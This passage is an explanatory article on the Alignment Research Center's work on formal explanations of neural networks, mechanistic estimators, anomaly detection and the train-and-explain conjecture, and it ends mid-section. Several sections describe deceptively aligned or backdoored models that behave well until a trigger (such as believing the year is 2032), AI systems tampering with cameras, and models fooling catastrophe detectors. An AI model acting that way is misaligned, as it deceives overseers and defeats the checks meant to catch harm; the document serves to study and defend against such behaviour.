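# Searching for formal explanations of neural networks during training, and whether the search is tractable

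## What a formal explanation of a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that determine what it does with an input, and the largest models have trillions of them. A second function, the loss, measures how badly the network did on an input. Gradient descent trains the network by running it on a batch of examples, computing which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss on that batch, making those changes, and repeating with a new batch. Nobody picks the final parameters by hand, and training a network does not reveal what procedure they carry out.

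A formal explanation of a neural network is a string in a formal language that describes the network's structure in a way that lets an algorithm predict the network's behaviour. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano in 2021, whose mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks at its Berkeley office, mentions ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical among AI safety groups. ARC wants one algorithm to build the explanation while the network trains, and a second to predict the network's behaviour from it. ARC has also called formal explanations heuristic explanations, heuristic arguments, or advice.

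Christiano (2026), in *returning to arc*, illustrates the problem with an easy experiment, which is to generate mathematics problems from some simple distribution and count how many the language model GPT-5.6 solves. When an experiment in physics or number theory gives a surprising result, people have nearly always eventually worked out why, and their analysis agrees with the measurement. Nobody can do this for GPT-5.6. People can learn its success rate only by running it, and since nobody knows why it succeeds, nobody can say which change in the problems would make it fail.

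### Where testing and proof run out

Machine learning relies almost entirely on sampling, which means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) observe in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that gradient descent is a sampling method, because each step estimates the average loss from a few examples. They compare this with estimating an integral by evaluating the function at random points. That works, but a formula for the integral, when there is one, gives a better answer with less effort.

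Sampling works worst for rare events. An event of probability *p* occurs about once in 1/*p* runs, so a tester who does a billion runs will probably never see anything rarer than one in a billion. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that users query the most popular models billions of times a day, so even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. A small probability can also become a large one when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then behaves completely differently. To catch this, testers would have to write documents that convince the model it is 2032, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies between them.

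A harder case uses a cryptographic hash function, which is quick to compute but very hard to invert. If a network misbehaves only on inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros, a tester has no practical way to find such an input, although someone who inspected the network's internals might see the check.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and developers then train the model to behave well on them. This can only correct failures that somebody has found, and the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists ways it can miss others. Ordinary users may enter inputs the red team never considered, and attackers may search harder than the red team did. A model may also behave well during training because it detects signs that it is in training.

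A mathematical proof about the network would cover every input, whether or not anyone had found it. Formal verification, the attempt to prove such guarantees, has had some success with small models. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) on an algorithmic task and wrote several proofs that its accuracy was at least some bound. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the tightest possible bound. The shortest states only that accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave tighter bounds for their length, which is some evidence that better understanding is associated with shorter proofs. But the best available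 bound got looser as the proofs got shorter, and the long proofs are infeasible for a large network.

ARC thinks the problem is the notion of proof itself. A proof must account for every way in which one part of a network could affect another, including incidental ways that make no difference to what the network does, and it must assume the worst about each. In effect, it must prove that there is no further structure, which mathematicians find very hard to do. For example, treating the decimal digits of π as random immediately gives an estimate that one tenth of them are 0, but a proof must rule out every hidden pattern that might favour some digit. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) give a similar example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about gas spreading through a room. The standard way of estimating diffusion would go badly wrong in a physical system that gave rise to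 complex life, so proving the estimate correct amounts to proving that life is unlikely to evolve there.

### The presumption of independence

ARC's alternative is to assume that there is no structure until somebody points some out. Christiano and colleagues call the basic rule the presumption of independence. If X and Y are two quantities and nothing is known about how they are related, take the average of their product to be the product of their averages:

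E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

The guess is provisional. Anyone who notices a connection between X and Y can overturn it, and the estimate then changes.

The smallest useful example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. Take a circuit with three input bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, that computes

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

It outputs 1 an eighth of the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time. When the first is true, x₂ is 1, so the second depends only on x₃ and is true half the time, which gives 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Treating the brackets as independent would give 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, half the correct value, because it ignores that x₂ appears in both.

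In this case the explanation is whatever points out that the two brackets share x₂. For any two quantities, E[XY] equals E[X]E[Y] plus their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The presumption of independence sets the covariance to zero. Its actual value here is 1/16, so the estimate is too low by exactly that amount. An explanation of this circuit could therefore be as short as an instruction to keep track of the covariance between the two brackets. A circuit with a million gates has about half a trillion pairs of gates and far more triples. There are too many to track, and an explanation is useful because it picks out the few that matter. Christiano and colleagues built an estimator that takes explanations of this form, but judged it inadequate because it sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

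Ignoring structure can also make a guess too high. In another small circuit from their paper, two gates that share an input feed into an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Treating the two gates as independent gives a 30/64 probability that the circuit outputs 1, but the true probability is 16/64.

Number theory has examples where presuming independence works well and where it fails badly. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. All the corrections mathematicians know of raise that estimate by about 30%, and the corrected figure appears to fit the data. The same argument also gives N/(ln N)² for x and x + 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Nothing in the original calculation reveals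 this error. Because an estimate of this kind isn't proved, its reliability depends on how thoroughly people have searched for structure that breaks the independence assumption.

People who study networks by experiment already accept conclusions that might be wrong. Researchers examining an image-recognition network found a curve-detecting neuron that feeds into a later curve-detecting neuron, and concluded that the first helps to drive the second. A third neuron might cancel the effect, but they presumed that none did because no one had found one. ARC regards this as an informal version of the reasoning used in a formal explanation.

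### An estimator and its explanation

To make the reasoning formal, ARC splits it between two objects. The explanation, π, describes structure in the network. The estimator, G, is an algorithm that takes the network and π and returns an estimate of some average property of the network's output, such as how often it outputs 1. This split is modelled on formal logic, where a proof is separate from the program that checks it. A proof checker returns "don't know" until it has a complete proof, and then "true" or "false", whereas an estimator always returns a number. With no explanation, that number is a default guess, and better explanations should lead to better guesses.

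A valid argument should improve G's estimate, but it can also make it worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, nothing more is known, and G estimates their sum as 0. Someone then proves that A is +1, so G raises its estimate to 1. If B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the valid argument has moved the estimate further from it. Christiano and colleagues accept that this will sometimes happen by chance. They add that someone who tries to mislead an estimator by choosing which true facts to show it will usually succeed, so how the explanation was found matters a good deal.

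The description of an estimator so far also fits sampling. ARC wants to exclude sampling, so it asks for mechanistic estimates, meaning estimates deduced from a network's structure. ARC uses the following case to separate the two. A function takes *n* bits and returns a number. The only available explanation is crude. It suggests an average of 0 and gives no other useful information. The estimator has time to try a hundred inputs, and the function returns 1 each time. What should its estimate be for the average over all 2ⁿ inputs?

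Sampling gives 1, while a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, which is below 10⁻²⁷ for *n* = 100. The mechanistic estimator corrects its total for the hundred points whose values it has been given, but leaves the others at 0 because it has no structural information linking them to those hundred.

This seems perverse, because if the function really does return 1 everywhere, sampling gives the right answer and the mechanistic estimate is about as wrong as it could be. Christiano and colleagues concede that a run of identical results from random inputs is strong evidence, stronger than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because a heuristic argument may leave something out. They object that the evidence shows only that some reason exists, not what it is. One could collect the same evidence from a circuit that a cryptographer had deliberately made incomprehensible. ARC believes that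 a function which always returns 1 must have a short explanation of that fact (an instance of what it calls the no-coincidence principle), and that G should return 1 if and only if it has that explanation.

Avoiding extrapolation from test results makes more sense for trained networks than for arbitrary functions, because gradient descent has shaped a network's parameters to produce good behaviour on the inputs people look at. Hilton's model would pass even a million tests run before 2032, so an estimator that extrapolated from those tests would predict that the model behaves well on other inputs too.

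The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule, given in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule also applies to parts of the network, so if two neurons fired together on a hundred sampled inputs, the estimator may not presume that they generally do. A mechanistic estimator may still use random choices. One example is estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Both a sampling estimator and a mechanistic one may pick *m* numbers at random and add up their scores. The sampling estimator then divides the total by *m*, because it assumes that the chosen numbers represent the rest. The mechanistic estimator divides by 2³⁰, because it starts from the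 presumption that the two kinds of number are equally common. Christiano and colleagues note that removing the randomness does not turn sampling into deduction, since one can replace the random inputs with a fixed list that merely looks random and learn no more about why the function behaves as it does.

### What structure buys

So far the mechanistic estimator has mostly looked like the more cautious of the two. ARC's reason for wanting it is that, with a good explanation, it can be enormously cheaper. *Competing with sampling* supposes that a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold together, that each holds on one input in a million, and that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

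10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling needs about 10¹⁸ runs to observe the catastrophe once. Someone who knows the structure can instead estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about a million runs for each, and multiply the probabilities. This takes around three million runs and doesn't require finding an input that causes the catastrophe.

The example is a hybrid, since it measures the frequencies of the three conditions by sampling and deduces only how they combine. A strict mechanistic estimator would have to deduce the frequencies as well, which ARC expects to take even less computation where the conditions have structure of their own. The assumption that the conditions are independent matters more. If they always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A model that chose to cause harm might bring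 about all three at once. This common cause would play the same role as the shared x₂ in the small circuit, and an explanation that missed it would underestimate the risk.

Real networks will contain structure far more tangled than three conditions joined by "and". ARC does not expect people to follow the explanation, which may be as large and unreadable as the network. This is the main difference from most interpretability research, which studies a network's internals to give people a partial understanding of it. ARC wants a full understanding, but only an algorithm needs to have it. Christiano and colleagues place formal explanations between the two established approaches, proof and interpretability. A machine can process them, as it can a proof, but they remain uncertain and open to revision, as an interpretability researcher's account does. Nobody knows whether large networks work in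 ways a person could understand, and ARC's approach does not require that they do. But because no person will judge whether an explanation is sensible, ARC needs some other standard for a good one. Its current standard, the matching sampling principle, is that the resulting estimates should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

ARC has two uses in mind for formal explanations. One is low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model would produce a catastrophic output on some broad class of inputs, even when nobody can find an input that triggers one. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability. Even a rough estimate could be useful. A model that only pretends to be safe will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested, and ARC argues that this would make its probability of catastrophe much higher than an honest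 model's, though both probabilities might be far too small to measure by sampling. The method needs a second program to recognise catastrophic outputs, and a clever enough model might fool that program.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the proposed answer to that weakness. Given an explanation of why a model's outputs normally look good, it would flag any output that looks good for a different reason. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a smiling face will appear on a camera. Normally it predicts this because someone will be standing there smiling, but one day it makes the same prediction because someone will tamper with the camera. A test of outputs alone cannot separate the two cases, but an account of the mechanism might. This aim is much less developed. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture,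 and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models achieve a low loss.

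## The argument for searching during training

Low probability estimation and anomaly detection both assume that an algorithm can find the explanation in the first place. In 2022 Christiano divided ARC's plan into three steps. The first was to define formally what counts as an explanation. The second was to find explanations specific enough to separate a smiling person from a doctored camera image, and the third was to check whether a particular output happened for the reason the explanation gives. He expected significant progress on the first and third within six months. For the second he had no simple story about why it should be feasible, and he named it the main technical risk. He set out his case that it might be feasible anyway in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*

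Christiano thought this was a fairly modest goal by the standards of interpretability. Suppose one neuron in a model represented its belief that a person is in front of the camera. Finding that neuron would be the hard part of explaining why the model predicts faces, and would also make it possible to tell a real face from tampering. Real networks will represent such beliefs in messier ways, but both tasks still depend on finding the representation. ARC asks for less than most interpretability researchers do, because nobody has to read its explanations. It may ask for more in one respect, since an explanation that satisfies people might not be a valid formal argument.

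### From size to search time

With a formal definition of explanations and an estimator that can score them, finding an explanation becomes a search problem. An algorithm can try candidates and keep the ones that score well, without anyone knowing in advance what a good explanation looks like. But a search problem can be hard even when candidates are quick to check. Factoring a huge number is one example, and some encryption relies on its difficulty.

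Christiano was optimistic because of how the size of an explanation might compare with the size of the model. Suppose a model is a string of 20 bits and only one of the roughly one million settings works. A random search for it takes about a million tries. A random search for a 20-bit explanation takes no longer, but one for a 30-bit explanation takes about a thousand times as long. The simplest hope is therefore that explanations are no larger than the models they explain. For example, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters, and the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output. If an explanation of that correlation fits in 175 billion parameters, a random search for it would take no longer than a random search for GPT-3 itself. Neither search is feasible in practice, so the argument is only about their relative difficulty.

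Parameter counts alone don't determine whether an explanation is as easy to find as a model. Scoring a candidate explanation must also take about as much compute as scoring a candidate model, or the same number of tries will take more compute. Large networks also tend to have many settings that work equally well, which makes a working model easier to find. If a thousand of the million settings work, a random search finds a model in about a thousand tries, and an explanation is as easy to find only if it fits in 10 bits. The explanation's length in bits therefore can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the expected number of tries needed to find the model, which may be far less than the model's full size.

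Local search is closer to real training than guessing all the parameters at once. It tries small random changes to a model and keeps those that lower the loss. Even if the final model has a small explanation, changing one parameter during training might call for a completely different explanation, and the search would have to start again. Christiano therefore needs the claim to hold at every step. If the explanation at step N is good enough, a good enough explanation at step N + 1 must differ from it by no more than the new model differs from the old one. Then, if it took a million tries to find a helpful change to the model, about a million tries should also find the matching change to the explanation. The process starts with an untrained network, whose random parameters contain no learned structure to explain.

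The difficult case is a small change with large effects. For example, a network might develop machinery for one purpose, and a small change might then connect it to a second purpose. An explanation of only the network's current behaviour would then need a major revision, while one that had included the machinery as it formed would need only to add the new connection. The stepwise claim is therefore much more believable if the explanation describes the network's structure, including parts that have little effect yet.

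ARC considers it very plausible that a method that handles local search can also handle gradient descent, but Christiano gave no argument for this. Gradient descent doesn't guess, so the number of random tries no longer measures how hard something is to find. Christiano concedes in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that one learning problem could be easier for gradient descent than another, even when the second needs no more parameters. This concession applies directly to finding a model and finding its explanation.

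### Gliders

Christiano did not think the size claim was true as it stood. His counterexample is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead. These rules take perhaps 200 bits to state. But the only explanation for a certain correlation on the grid might be the behaviour of one particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes about 250 bits to specify. A random search for the explanation would then take 2⁵⁰ times as long as a random search for the rules, or about a million billion times. Larger patterns would increase the gap without limit.

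*Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) gives an example of how a pattern can explain a correlation. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears after four steps, one square further right and one further down. In the example, scientists who don't know the game's rules watch two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists train a model that reproduces these readings, without knowing that it works by filling a large grid at random, with a tenth of the cells alive, and running the rules for 1,000 steps.

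With no explanation, an estimator treats the cells as independent, so it treats the sensors as independent too. The explanation adds that the starting grid contains a glider with probability about 0.004% per cell, and that the squares ahead of the glider are fairly likely to be empty. If the glider starts on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B. This raises the estimate to about 0.004%, forty times the default but less than half the true rate. The explanation is still crude. It leaves out gliders that form later, which makes the estimate too low, and it underestimates how much debris will be in the way, which makes the estimate too high.

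Gliders can explain the correlation only because they are common. At a rate of 0.004% per cell, a random grid of a million cells starts with about 40. A search that generates random cells and simulates them should find a glider after about 25,000 cells, and the model simulates far more than that. Christiano bases his repair on this observation. A pattern has a large effect on the model's output only if it often arises by chance when the model runs, so a search that uses no more compute than running the model should find it too.

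A real glider can be described in far fewer than 200 bits, so it only illustrates the patterns that break the size claim. The repair also works for those patterns. If each cell were alive half the time, a given arrangement of 250 cells would appear at about one place in 2²⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁷⁵. The grid would have to be about that large for the arrangement to matter, and then running the model would take as much computation as the search. Otherwise the pattern would have to grow out of more common ones, and the search could grow it in the same way.

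Together, the size argument and the repair give the bound ARC hopes for, that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding the model and running it. Training already does both, so a search for the explanation could keep pace with training using a comparable amount of compute. ARC has since restated the bound as a conjecture with explicit limits on time and length. In 2022 Christiano claimed only that the bound looked plausible and that ARC had not yet found a clear counterexample.

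### Where the bound could fail

A search that simulates random cells will produce gliders along with a lot of debris, and must then identify which pattern accounts for the correlation. The estimator can in principle do this by testing how much each pattern improves the estimate. But the repair covers only the compute needed to produce the pattern, and testing thousands of candidates might take much more compute than running the model.

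Rare causes are a more serious problem, given what ARC wants explanations for. The two sensors sometimes fire in sequence by coincidence. Christiano also supposes, for illustration, that 0.000001% of the time the cause is an acorn, a small pattern that sprawls across the grid for thousands of steps. A machine made of live cells that imitates a glider to fool the scientists would be rarer still. A limited search will find gliders and probably miss the machine. This may not matter for anomaly detection. *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a case in which gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for the rest. The detector should flag an acorn because an explanation can omit acorns and still cover nearly all of the correlation. But an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe will be too low if the explanation behind it omits a rare cause.

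The other half of the bound may help with this. If gradient descent built a harmful mechanism into the weights, then training did the computation needed to find it, and a search running alongside should have been able to find it with a similar amount of computation. This does not cover harm that training never selected for and that is so rare that it would not be expected even once during training.

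Four years later, in *returning to arc*, Christiano stated the bet more simply, as the claim that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He put the chance that this is true at less than 50–50. His evidence is that mathematicians have reliably explained by hand what they found by hand. This is some support for the idea that whoever discovers a phenomenon can also explain it. It is weaker support for a limit on how much more work the explanation takes, because an explanation in mathematics can arrive long after the discovery, and a method that took a century longer than training would be useless to ARC.

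A commenter objected that this sounded like a bet on P = NP, the proposition that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think it is false. Christiano replied that ARC's bet might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. The two claims differ because ARC only needs an explanation of a particular network to be easy to find for an algorithm run alongside gradient descent as it finds that network. It doesn't need every explanation that an estimator can check to be easy to find.

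### What finished weights may hide

ARC's second reason for searching during training is that an algorithm that sees only the finished network may be at a large disadvantage. Cryptographers study ways to obfuscate a program, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can follow how. The relevant kind here is indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same length compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers proposed the idea in 2001, but for almost twenty years, attempts to build such an obfuscator relied on heuristics or newly invented assumptions. Then Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build one from four assumptions that cryptographers already had good reason to accept.

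Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies this to neural networks in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. A network embodies an algorithm, so in principle somebody could obfuscate it. According to Winer, no efficient observer could then learn anything from the finished weights except the network's input-output behaviour, and in the worst case the usual ways of analysing a network would be hopeless. ARC plans to get around this by watching training and recording new structures as they form.

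Winer's wording is slightly too strong. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can hide everything except input-output behaviour for every program. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that the rewritten program reveals no more than any other program of similar length that computes the same function. This weaker guarantee still causes serious trouble. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), ARC researchers analysed a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function, receives a random input as the trigger, and makes a second function that behaves differently on the trigger and almost identically everywhere else. The defender is given either the first function with an ordinary random input or the second with its trigger, and has to say which. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the attacker can ensure that no efficient defender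 does noticeably better than guessing. The researchers also proved that an efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions the attacker chooses from can be learned efficiently from examples, so the defender's difficulty depends on that class being rich enough to allow obfuscation.

ARC studied this game because a function with a trigger resembles a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well only until it finds signs that training is over. However, the theorem does not show that gradient descent produces obfuscated networks. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* accepts that ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction. It considers a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, and notes that researchers understand very little about how most trained networks work. This lack of understanding is weak evidence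 of obfuscation, because people fail to understand many things that are not hard in the cryptographer's sense. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works on every possible circuit, but leaves open whether one could work on the networks that gradient descent produces.

The theorem also doesn't show that watching training would be enough. In the game, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two functions apart, and ARC takes this as a sign that information about training might help in the same way. But unlike a key, which is short and ready to use, a record of training is a huge number of tiny parameter changes that an algorithm would still have to interpret. ARC suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation. This version would match training much more closely, and a positive result would be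 far better evidence for ARC's plan than the analogy with a key.

In Winer's rough description, an algorithm watching the training would add each fact to the explanation as the network learned it. For example, a network might learn that certain compounds make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If it later used those compounds in a harmful plan, the estimator would also have that fact and would raise its estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Winer thinks extracting all such facts from a finished model would be completely infeasible, but extracting them during training is likely possible. If so, developers might have to retrain from scratch any model they had trained without the algorithm.

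The training process is itself a kind of explanation. AlphaZero, a game-playing network from DeepMind, learned without human training data, so the rules of its games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its parameters. A short program containing these would describe AlphaZero completely, however scrambled its weights looked, but running it would take as long as training AlphaZero. Winer speculates that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. He admits that many of his thoughts on finding and using structure are half-baked, and that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. He says continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

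### Telling good mechanisms from bad

Christiano also argued that if explanations turn out to be intractable, other approaches to alignment may be in trouble too. Suppose an AI system predicts the results of possible actions and chooses one after which the cameras will show people as safe. Some of these actions keep people safe, and others tamper with the cameras. Keeping people safe may get harder over time, for instance because hostile AI systems become more sophisticated. Eventually most of the actions that lead to a good picture would involve tampering, and the system would need a way to tell the two kinds apart. Christiano calls the claim that an efficient search can find a test for this "tractability of discrimination".

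If the claim is false, developers can't train a second network to tell real safety from tampering, however many correctly labeled examples they gather. Training can't produce an efficient test if none exists or if gradient descent can't reach it. ARC usually describes its problem as eliciting what a model knows, but it acknowledges that in this case there would be a deep sense in which the model didn't know that it was tampering.

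The hardest case Christiano has found comes from number theory. Fermat's test for whether a number *n* is prime picks a random *a* below *n* and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves the same remainder as *a* on division by *n*. Primes always pass. Almost all other numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all happen to divide 560. So, as with the smiling face on camera, two quite different mechanisms can lead a number to pass the test. If an AI system searched for a large number that passed Fermat's test and had some property rare among primes, it might well return a Carmichael number.

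Better tests exist, such as the Miller–Rabin test, which looks for a number other than 1 and *n* − 1 whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*. No such number exists when *n* is prime, but 67 is one for 561, because 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. So a test can separate the two mechanisms here, and in 2022 Christiano knew of no example where the mechanisms were clearly different but no efficient test could separate them.

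He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the general claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. A claim about all possible circuits is so broad that failing to find a counterexample is only weak evidence for it, especially when nobody has defined what makes two mechanisms different. The primality example is also less reassuring than it looks. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they found a reliable replacement in the 1970s, and ARC knows of no automatic way to get from the first to the second. Gradient descent might likewise find the equivalent of Fermat's test but never the equivalent of its replacement.

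If discrimination between real safety and tampering failed, other approaches would suffer along with ARC's plan. Interpretability would not help, since understanding a model cannot produce an efficient test that doesn't exist. Debate, in which AI systems argue about a proposed action in front of a human judge, would also fail if the best plans came from a model whose predictions nobody could sort into real safety and tampering. Developers would have to rely on some other fact about tampering. For example, they might make the sensors so robust that tampering was harder than doing the task properly, though Christiano found it frightening to depend on the defender having the physical advantage.

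However, this argument protects ARC's bet less than it might appear to. A sufficiently specific explanation should provide a way to discriminate. For example, one could decide whether a glider caused a reading by checking whether the five cells appeared and whether their path was clear. So if discrimination is impossible, explanations of that kind are too, but they may be hard to find even if discrimination is possible. Christiano's intuition was that an argument that discrimination is possible would more likely than not extend to finding explanations, but he had no proof. Finding explanations could turn out to be intractable even though good labels and ordinary training were enough to detect tampering, in which case only ARC's approach would fail.

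### If the search proves intractable

Christiano thought ARC's work would still have some value even if nobody could find explanations for arbitrary models, provided the other two steps succeeded. Algorithms that fail in the worst case might still find explanations in practice. Interpretability researchers would have a precise goal and a way to measure progress toward it, so they could tell whether they understood a given model well enough, even if they couldn't understand every possible model. Concrete cases where the search failed would show where the difficulty lies. ARC would also have solved several other problems in AI safety, except for the step of finding explanations.

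Christiano argued that even if ARC's approach moves the whole difficulty of alignment into finding explanations, a well-defined search problem is progress in itself, because much of the traditional difficulty of alignment lies in saying what one wants. In 2022 he planned to spend closer to 30% than 70% of ARC's research effort on the search, partly because a better definition of "explanation" would make the search easier to study.

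The answer depends on having the definition. By 2026 ARC had estimators that worked for some kinds of network, but Winer reported that it still had no general account of how to encode structure, and the third step had no precise conjecture. The benefits that Christiano expected even if the search failed depend on those same two steps, so ARC does not yet have most of them.

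## The train-and-explain conjecture stated precisely

In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* turned Christiano's informal bound into a conjecture with explicit limits on an explanation's length, the time it takes to find, and the error of the estimates it produces. The post's basic claim, the matching sampling principle, is that a good enough explanation always exists. The train-and-explain conjecture adds that an algorithm can find one while the network trains.

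### The matching sampling principle

M is a network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and operations, and θ is its parameters. Together they define a function M_θ that takes a string x of *n* bits and returns a number. The task is to estimate the average of M_θ(x) when every x is equally likely. In ARC's safety applications, M_θ includes both the model and the program that recognises catastrophic outputs. M_θ then returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of catastrophe. Because random bits don't resemble real inputs, M_θ can also include a generative network that first turns them into realistic ones, such as pictures of animals.

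ARC's first attempt at the principle goes as follows. For every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every θ there is an explanation π of length at most O(|θ|), such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the time one run of the network takes;
- G's squared error is at most ε² · Var(M_θ(x)), where Var is the variance of the network's output over random inputs;
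- G is mechanistic.

The notation O(…) means "at most some constant multiple of". The limits on time and error match those that sampling achieves. The average of N independent runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N, so 1/ε² runs reduce this error to ε² times the variance.

With ε = 0.01, the estimator has time for about 10,000 forward passes. If the network outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 1/4. The squared error can then be at most 0.0001 × 0.25 = 0.000025, which corresponds to an error of 0.005. Halving ε halves the permitted error and allows four times as many forward passes.

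The conjecture introduces G before θ, so a single estimator has to work for every network with that architecture. It also introduces π before ε, so the same explanation has to support both rough and precise estimates.

The limit on error is very loose for rare events. If a catastrophe has probability one in a million, the variance is also about one in a million, so with ε = 0.01 the squared error can be as large as 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰. That permits an error of 10⁻⁵, ten times the probability itself, so an estimator that always returned 0 would meet the limit. Sampling is also poor at estimating rare events. Wu and colleagues note that with N samples it does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N.

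So matching sampling would not by itself be enough to measure the catastrophes ARC worries about. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling for every θ, however little structure the network has, will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. The principle doesn't guarantee this.

Without the requirement that G be mechanistic, the principle would be trivial, because sampling meets the other two conditions on average without explaining anything. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has only informal tests for this requirement. One, from *Competing with sampling*, is that a mechanistic method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though ARC concedes that this is not entirely correct. Michael Winer of ARC suggests another, which is whether the method breaks a network into pieces that "can't conspire against you". A single neuron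 is too simple to contain a harmful plan, but many neurons together could contain one, so the pieces need to be simple and, as far as anyone can tell, independent of each other.

ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. But until someone defines "mechanistic", nobody can prove or refute the principle in general. Researchers can only test it in particular cases where everyone agrees the method is mechanistic.

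### Ten bits out of a hundred

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses an example to explain why a mechanistic estimator could keep up with sampling. Consider a circuit with 100 input bits and one output bit. An estimator that treats all the gates as independent predicts that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs, because its typical error is then half a percentage point. If the outputs on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically be within 10⁻¹⁵ of one half. A gap of one percentage point therefore can't be chance, so ARC concludes that the circuit must have some structure that accounts for it.

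If several gates share inputs, as the two brackets shared x₂ in the earlier small circuit, π can include the resulting correlations, and G can use them to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

Or perhaps only the first 10 input bits affect the output. Those bits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, and the circuit outputs 1 on about 502 of them. Then π needs to supply only the fact that the other 90 bits make no difference. It can leave out the 49%. The share of heads in 1,024 coin flips typically differs from half by about 1.6 percentage points, so once we know that only 10 bits matter, 49% needs no further explanation. G has to compute it, and can do so exactly by running the circuit on all 1,024 settings, which is well within its budget of 10,000 runs. An estimate from 1,024 randomly sampled inputs would typically be off by about 1.6 points.

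G runs the circuit here, as a sampling estimator would, but it can extend the results of 1,024 runs to 2¹⁰⁰ inputs only because π shows that the remaining bits are irrelevant.

If ε is larger and G has time for only 512 runs, G can check half the settings and assume that the circuit outputs 1 on half of the others. If the outputs behave like coin flips, the expected squared error is 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for sampling. This fourfold improvement is useful but modest, and cases like it are why ARC claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. Once π has described all the structure, the remaining facts are unrelated, and no method can learn them without checking each one.

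### An explanation that contains the answer

In this form the principle has a loophole, because π can contain the average output of M_θ without explaining it. π is then short, and G can quickly copy out the average with zero error.

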